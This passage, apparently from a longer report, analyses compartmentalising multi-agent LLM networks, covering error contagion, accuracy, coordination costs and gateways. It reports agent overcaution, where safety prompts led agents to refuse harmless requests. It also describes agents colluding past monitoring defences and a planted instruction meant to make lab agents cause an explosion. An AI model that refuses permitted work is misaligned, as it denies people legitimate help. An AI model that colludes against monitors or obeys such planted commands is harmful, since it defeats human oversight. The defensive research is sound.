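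Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, makes a more general objection in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He argues that sufficiently intelligent systems might coordinate by reasoning about one another's code, and that setting them against each other would then stop working. His argument concerns systems far more capable than those Drexler's critics could test at the time, and it doesn't show that such systems would actually coordinate. Drexler's proposal is also easier to apply to systems that answer separate questions than to agents that work together for weeks and have time to learn which of the others they can rely on.

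Experiments with current agents suggest that collusion needs its own defences. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences against different kinds of attack. In a set of coding tasks, two defences that used another model to check agents' actions each cut the success rate of a single compromised agent by 60 percentage points. None of the defences measurably reduced collusion. The experiment didn't test isolating groups of agents, so it doesn't show whether compartments would have done better.

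The danger of collusion complicates the earlier advice to give each team a different model, because all the agents in a team would then be copies of one model. Under the 10% assumption, if the copies always decide alike, a plot in such a team stays secret 90% of the time. Replacing one of the ten agents with one that runs on a different model and decides independently lowers this to 81%. Ten independent models would lower it to 35%, but the firm would need to find ten models good enough for the work, and 30 more to avoid sharing any between teams.

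## What compartments cost in accuracy and useful work

Premise 6 is that the protection compartments provide is worth the work lost. Firms connect agents to let them pool evidence, check one another and share work, and dividing the network loses some of these benefits.

The effect of cutting a link between agents depends on the work the link supported. *The Interaction Tax* studied teams that mix different models. On open-ended tasks, according to its summary, the first round of reading one another's work made solutions worse 57% of the time. The agents settled on one answer instead of exploring several. On tasks with clear rules, such as choosing the most valuable items that fit in a bag, criticism from other agents raised the success rate from zero to between 47% and 73%.

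### Enough neighbours to be right, few enough to be safe

A link that brings an agent useful evidence can also bring it an error. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, modeled both effects together and asked when a network can be both accurate and safe.

The accuracy model assumes that opinions are independent and that each is right with probability p. Each agent forms its own opinion, hears one from each neighbour and goes with the majority. The smallest number of neighbours an agent needs to reach a target accuracy is k*. If each opinion is right 65% of the time and the target is 90%, k* is 16, because a majority of 17 opinions (the agent's own and its neighbours') is right 90.1% of the time.

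For safety, they follow a single false claim. An agent that hears the claim either accepts and repeats it or rejects it, and the susceptibility q is the chance that it accepts. The exposure τ (tau) is the average number of times an affected agent passes the claim along one link before correcting itself. If every agent has k links, the reproduction number for errors is

R = q × τ × k

When agents have different numbers of links, the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix replaces k. This eigenvalue is at least the average number of links per agent.

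If every agent must reach the accuracy target, each needs at least k* links, so R is at least q × τ × k*. When that product is 1 or more, no network can meet the target and keep R below 1. When it is less than 1, the safest network that meets the target is one in which every agent has exactly k* links, if such a network exists.

Niu and colleagues illustrate this with 32 agents, the 65% and 90% figures above, and a τ of 0.12.

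| Susceptibility q | R with 16 links each | Links per agent that meet both demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | none |

At the lowest susceptibility, even a network that links every agent to every other is safe. At the highest, R stays below 1 only if an agent has at most 12 links, which give an accuracy of 87%. Accepting three percentage points less accuracy would therefore make a safe network possible. Agents whose opinions were each right 70% of the time would help more, because k* would fall from 16 to 8 and R could be as low as 0.64 even at the highest susceptibility.

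The threshold separates safe networks from dangerous ones less sharply than the table suggests. Niu and colleagues simulated the spread 500 times for each setting and counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven of the 32 agents repeated the claim. With q at 1/3, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs with 16 links per agent and 19.6% of runs with 30. With q at 2/3, they occurred in 26.6% and 58.4% of runs, respectively.

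### When each agent can send only so much

In the model so far, each new link adds exposure. If each agent instead has a fixed budget of messages and divides it among its neighbours, an agent with twice as many neighbours sends each of them half as many messages, so the total exposure it causes stays the same. With a budget of b, R is q × b, however densely the agents are connected.

Niu and colleagues prove this for every network in which each agent can send to at least one other and all agents are equally susceptible. In their simulations, the number of links still affected how often outbreaks reached seven agents, because R describes only the beginning of an outbreak. At the highest susceptibility, the share of runs with an outbreak ranged from 15.8% to 28.2%.

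The right assumption for the firm depends on how its agents communicate. An agent that writes a separate request to each colleague can send only a roughly fixed number of them. A file in a shared folder reaches every reader in full, so each new reader adds exposure. Removing links would reduce the early spread of errors through shared files, but not necessarily through separate requests.

### What this implies for compartments

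The theorem suggests, although Niu and colleagues don't draw this inference, that dividing a network into compartments limits how far an error can get but doesn't make it less likely to take off if each agent keeps the same number of links. When every agent has k links, the largest eigenvalue is k, regardless of where the links go. A network of tightly knit teams therefore has the same R as a thoroughly mixed network with the same number of links per agent.

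The firm's ring is a close example, with a largest eigenvalue of about 9.22, compared with exactly 9 for four teams with no links between them. Closing all four links between teams would lower R by only about 2%, but it would also keep an error that starts in one team from reaching more than ten agents. The calculation probably overstates how easily errors spread in dense teams, because an affected agent soon finds that its teammates have already heard the claim.

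In the model, an agent's accuracy depends on how many neighbours it has, and a neighbour in the same team counts as much as one outside it. Dividing the network therefore doesn't reduce accuracy as long as each compartment is large enough. If opinions are right 65% of the time, a fully linked compartment needs at least 17 members to reach 90% accuracy. The firm's teams of ten reach only 83%, while two teams of 20 would reach 91%. If opinions were right 70% of the time, nine members would be enough to reach 90%.

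Compartments also keep more of their accuracy when the operator isolates them. An ordinary data agent has all nine of its neighbours inside the team, so its accuracy stays at 83% after isolation. In a random network with the same number of links, isolating a typical group of ten would leave about two neighbours per agent and lower the group's average accuracy to about 70%. The accuracy of the other 30 agents would fall to about 80%.

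These figures depend heavily on the assumption that opinions are independent. If the correlation between agents' errors were above about 0.06, then by the earlier formula for the effective number of models, no number of agents would be worth 17 independent ones. Members of a team are also likely to share sources and often a model, so a colleague in another team may contribute more new evidence than a tenth teammate. In that case, dividing the network would remove some of its most useful links.

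The theorem requires every agent to reach the target, but the firm may only need the final report to be right, which offers a way around it. If one checker collects opinions from 16 agents that have no contact with one another, the checker reaches 90% accuracy, while the largest eigenvalue of this star-shaped network is only 4. Even at the highest susceptibility in the example, R is 0.32. However, the 16 agents remain only 65% accurate, and the final report depends entirely on the checker.

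### A small test with real agents

Niu and colleagues also tested six grok-4.3 agents, giving each two, four or five links and planting a false answer to a made-up question with two possible answers. Across 36 questions, an average of 0.67 neighbours accepted the false answer from the first agent when agents had two links, 1.33 when they had four and 1.67 when they had five. One third of exposed neighbours accepted it in every network, so extra links spread the error only by exposing more agents.

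The experiment's design largely determined that one third in advance. The researchers told each agent how reliable its own source was, from 74% to 90%, and labelled the false report from a neighbour as 80% reliable. In all 420 decisions, agents believed whichever source had the higher figure. Only two of the six sources were below 80%, so only the agents with those sources could accept the error.

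On 12 of the questions, the researchers let the error spread until it stopped. It reached 20% of the other agents when each had two links, and 33% when each had four or five. Four links were enough for it to reach every agent that could accept it. The experiment confirms that more links expose more agents to an error, but it doesn't show how readily agents accept another agent's mistake when nobody has told them how reliable that agent is.

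### How much work depends on links

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models and giving every arrangement the same computing budget. In independent teams, agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In centralised teams, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results. The table gives the change in average success compared with a single agent.

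| Task | Independent agents | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Office tasks | −11% | −1% |
| Web research | −35% | 0% |
| Software repair | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in a game | −70% | −50% |

In financial analysis, agents that never communicated achieved about 70% of the centralised team's gain. One agent could study company filings while another read the news, and neither needed the other's work until the end. In the planning game, each step depended on the one before, and every way of dividing the work made the results worse. This suggests placing the boundaries between compartments where the work already splits into independent parts, and keeping a chain of dependent steps inside one compartment or even one agent.

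A poorly placed boundary can make coordination fail more often. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, found that large groups coordinated successfully more than 90% of the time with the best network and less than 30% with the worst. This fits the earlier evidence that agents in sparse networks are slow to agree.

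But links also take up time. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns a team needs grows faster than its size, roughly as

2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

where n is the number of agents. This gives about 157 turns for a team of ten and 1,600 for a single team of 40, so four separate teams would need about 630 between them. The researchers tested no more than nine agents, so the exact saving is speculative, but it suggests that part of the cost of dividing a large network comes back as less time spent on coordination.

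Teams also helped less when a single agent was good at the task, and extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind today's best, which probably exceed 45% on more tasks. As in the voting model, better agents need fewer links, so compartments should cause smaller losses in accuracy and useful work as agents improve.

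### Do isolated agents make 17 times as many errors?

A figure from the same research seems to count against compartments. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a January 2026 article for Google Research, reports that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while centralised teams limited this to 4.4 times because the orchestrator acted as a "validation bottleneck".

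According to the revised paper, these numbers estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the amount of text in records of each run. They don't count wrong results. The paper estimates that task failures rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates were 46.6% for single agents, 46.3% for centralised teams and 37.0% for independent agents, so independent agents failed about 18% more often than single ones. In an analysis that allowed for other differences between the arrangements, error amplification on its own had no significant effect on performance.

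The independent agents also couldn't pick up errors from one another, since they didn't communicate, but they did worse because nobody checked their work. Each of the firm's teams has ten members that can check one another's work, so isolating a team is much less drastic than isolating each agent.

Checking reduced omissions more than numerical errors. Centralised teams left out necessary context in 8% of cases, compared with 16–25% for single agents, but still made numerical errors in 18%, compared with 21–24%. This is discouraging for a firm whose typical mistake is a wrong market figure.

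### The security tax

Some defences reduce useful work without cutting any links, because they make agents suspicious. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025), Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. An attacker sent one agent an instruction designed to cause an explosion, and agents often passed versions of it to other agents. The researchers tested two kinds of defence. One added a safety instruction to each agent's prompt, and the other, called a vaccine, gave each agent a false memory of having handled a malicious message safely. Each had a passive form, in which the agent only refused, and an active form, in which it also warned the others or worked against the spread.

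They measured security by how often the laboratory avoided an explosion, and cooperation by how often agents followed instructions that were odd but harmless.

| Defence | No explosion | Followed harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 87% |
| Passive instruction | 87% | 52% |
| Active instruction | 88% | 61% |
| Passive vaccine | 83% | 88% |
| Active vaccine | 90% | 88% |

The instructions made the laboratory safer, but agents then refused many harmless requests. One version of GPT-4o followed only 17% of harmless requests, down from 92%. The vaccines didn't lower this rate, so a security tax is not inevitable. It seems to arise when a defence can't distinguish dangerous messages from unusual ones.

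The study used models from 2024 or earlier and didn't test compartments, and following an odd instruction is only a rough measure of cooperation. A closed link is the extreme case of the same problem because it blocks every message, but it affects only traffic across the boundary, so agents in the same compartment can still trust one another.

### When reunited teams misunderstand each other

Some of the harm from containment appears only after the operator reopens the links between compartments. Suppose the data team starts reporting sales in thousands during a week of isolation, while the writing team still expects single units. When the link reopens, the data team will send 5,200 for sales of 5.2 million, and the writing team will report 5,200, even though no agent is faulty.

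In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) show how easily such a clash can arise. In one of their games, the first player sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light to signal to the second, who then guesses the animal. The players cannot agree beforehand on what the light means. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can instead give up 5 points to remove a wall so that the second sees the animal, which guarantees a total of 5.

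Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean a cat, so it did well when paired with itself. In one game with GPT-5.2, Gemini identified the choice as arbitrary but made it anyway, while GPT-5.2 treated a dog as the natural meaning. Pairs of different models scored well below the guaranteed 5 points. Given the game's payoffs, signalling is the better choice only if the players have more than a 75% chance of sharing a convention.

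Stronger models did not reliably choose the safe option more often. Two small models usually chose it, while several much larger ones did not, and the recent GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2. Following the advice to give each team a different model may therefore leave the teams with incompatible conventions even before they spend any time apart.

Separation can then entrench the difference. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), a defense of an earlier experiment on conventions, points out that a word agents use in their first successful exchanges can make it harder for the whole population to agree. The firm's bridge agents would bear most of the burden, as Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found for agents that connect groups with different conventions.

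A shared rulebook can prevent much of this. When Hayler and colleagues gave all the players the same written principles of coordination, the players consistently chose the safe option. The firm could likewise set units, file formats and the meaning of status labels before any cut, and have each team confirm them before reconnecting. A mistake in the rulebook would be a shared cause of failure, but the rulebook is short and rarely changes, so people can check it carefully.

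### False alarms and the balance of costs

Whether compartments save more work than they lose depends on how often the operator isolates a healthy team. Suppose the firm loses two days of total output to an uncontained fault, but only half a day if the operator isolates the affected team. Each successful isolation then saves a day and a half of output. Suppose also that isolating a healthy team by mistake halves the firm's output for half a day. Each mistake then loses a quarter of a day's output.

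The operator then loses time overall if there are more than six false alarms for each real fault. The detector described earlier classified 80% of agents correctly, but around nine in ten of its flags were false. An operator who isolated a team after every flag would lose 2.25 days to false alarms for every 1.5 days saved. Compartments would then leave the firm worse off even if they caused no losses on ordinary days.

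With only two false alarms per real fault, the division saves a net one day per fault. If it also reduces everyday output by 2%, or five days in a working year of 250, it saves time overall only if there are more than five faults a year. Fewer faults would be enough to justify it at a firm where each one costs far more because it reaches customers or damages equipment. The operator can also reduce the time lost to false alarms by finding a less drastic response than closing the link.

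### Permeability and gateways

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) treats the strength of a boundary as a matter of degree. It defines the permeability of a market in which AI agents trade as the extent to which events inside the market and events outside it can affect each other. A highly permeable market could pass on a sudden collapse like the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading drove share prices down within minutes. A completely sealed market would be useless, because nothing of value could come out.

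Tomašev and colleagues suggest partial insulation, for example by giving agents their own currency and placing human oversight where they exchange it for ordinary money. Agents could then trade quickly among themselves, with slower checks only at the boundary. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that no single participant controls the permeability of a whole economy. A firm can set the permeability of its own teams, but firms that share a network would need to agree on it.

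A gateway does for a compartment what the exchange points do for such a market. How useful it is depends on what it can detect, which varies with the kind of harm.

| What might cross | What the gateway must recognise | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong figure | The figure is false | A source that doesn't depend on the sending team |
| A false belief | Several messages repeat one team's view | A record of where each claim came from |
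| Too many requests | The receiving team is near its limit | A count of requests and the team's capacity |
| A hidden command | A message that should contain data tells the reader to act | Rules on what each sender may ask for |
| Harm split across messages | Messages that look harmless separately are dangerous together | A history of what has already crossed |
| A changed convention | A unit or format differs from the agreed one | The shared rulebook |

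The gateway can easily count requests without reading them. It can also redirect work to teams with spare capacity, which preserves the load sharing that a complete cut would end. Recognising a false figure is much harder because it looks just like a true one.

In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) propose comparing several answers and passing on the one that agrees best with a large enough group of the others. In their tests, this resisted every attack they tried and kept the system about as useful as before. But it depends on most of the answering agents being sound. If all ten data agents have copied the same wrong figure, their answers will agree and the gateway will let the figure through. To catch such an error, the comparison has to include a source outside the team.

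A gateway that judges messages one at a time can miss harm that is split across them. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, a report on tests of several agent systems, notes in its summary that dividing a task can lead agents to miss harmful requests. It also found that the safest network in one setting was the riskiest in another, so the firm would have to test a gateway on its own work.

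Groups of agents can exchange less information and still do good work. In *GoAgent*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built systems out of ready-made groups of agents and trained a program to choose which groups to use and which to link. Part of the program filters out information irrelevant to the task when it makes these choices. The resulting systems averaged 93.84% accuracy on six sets of tasks and used about 17% less text than earlier methods. But because the filter targets irrelevant information, it may let through errors that are relevant to the task, such as a wrong market figure in a market report.

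*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists as an open problem how to control the flow of information between agents at scale without losing the efficiency of collaboration. But even an imperfect gateway can be far better than a closed link. Suppose 1% of the data team's messages contain a wrong figure, and the gateway stops 90% of those but also 5% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 messages, it stops nine of the ten wrong ones and about 50 of the 990 correct ones. A closed link would stop all ten wrong messages, but also all 990 correct ones.

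On an ordinary day, about 85% of the messages this gateway stops are correct, and a firm may not tolerate that much interference. If the operator has good reason to suspect the data team and 30% of its messages are wrong, only about 11% of the stopped messages are correct. The firm could therefore check a small sample of messages on ordinary days and apply the full check when it suspects a problem. Even then, the gateway would let through 30 of the 300 wrong figures in every 1,000 messages. If even one of them could do serious damage, the operator should close the link.
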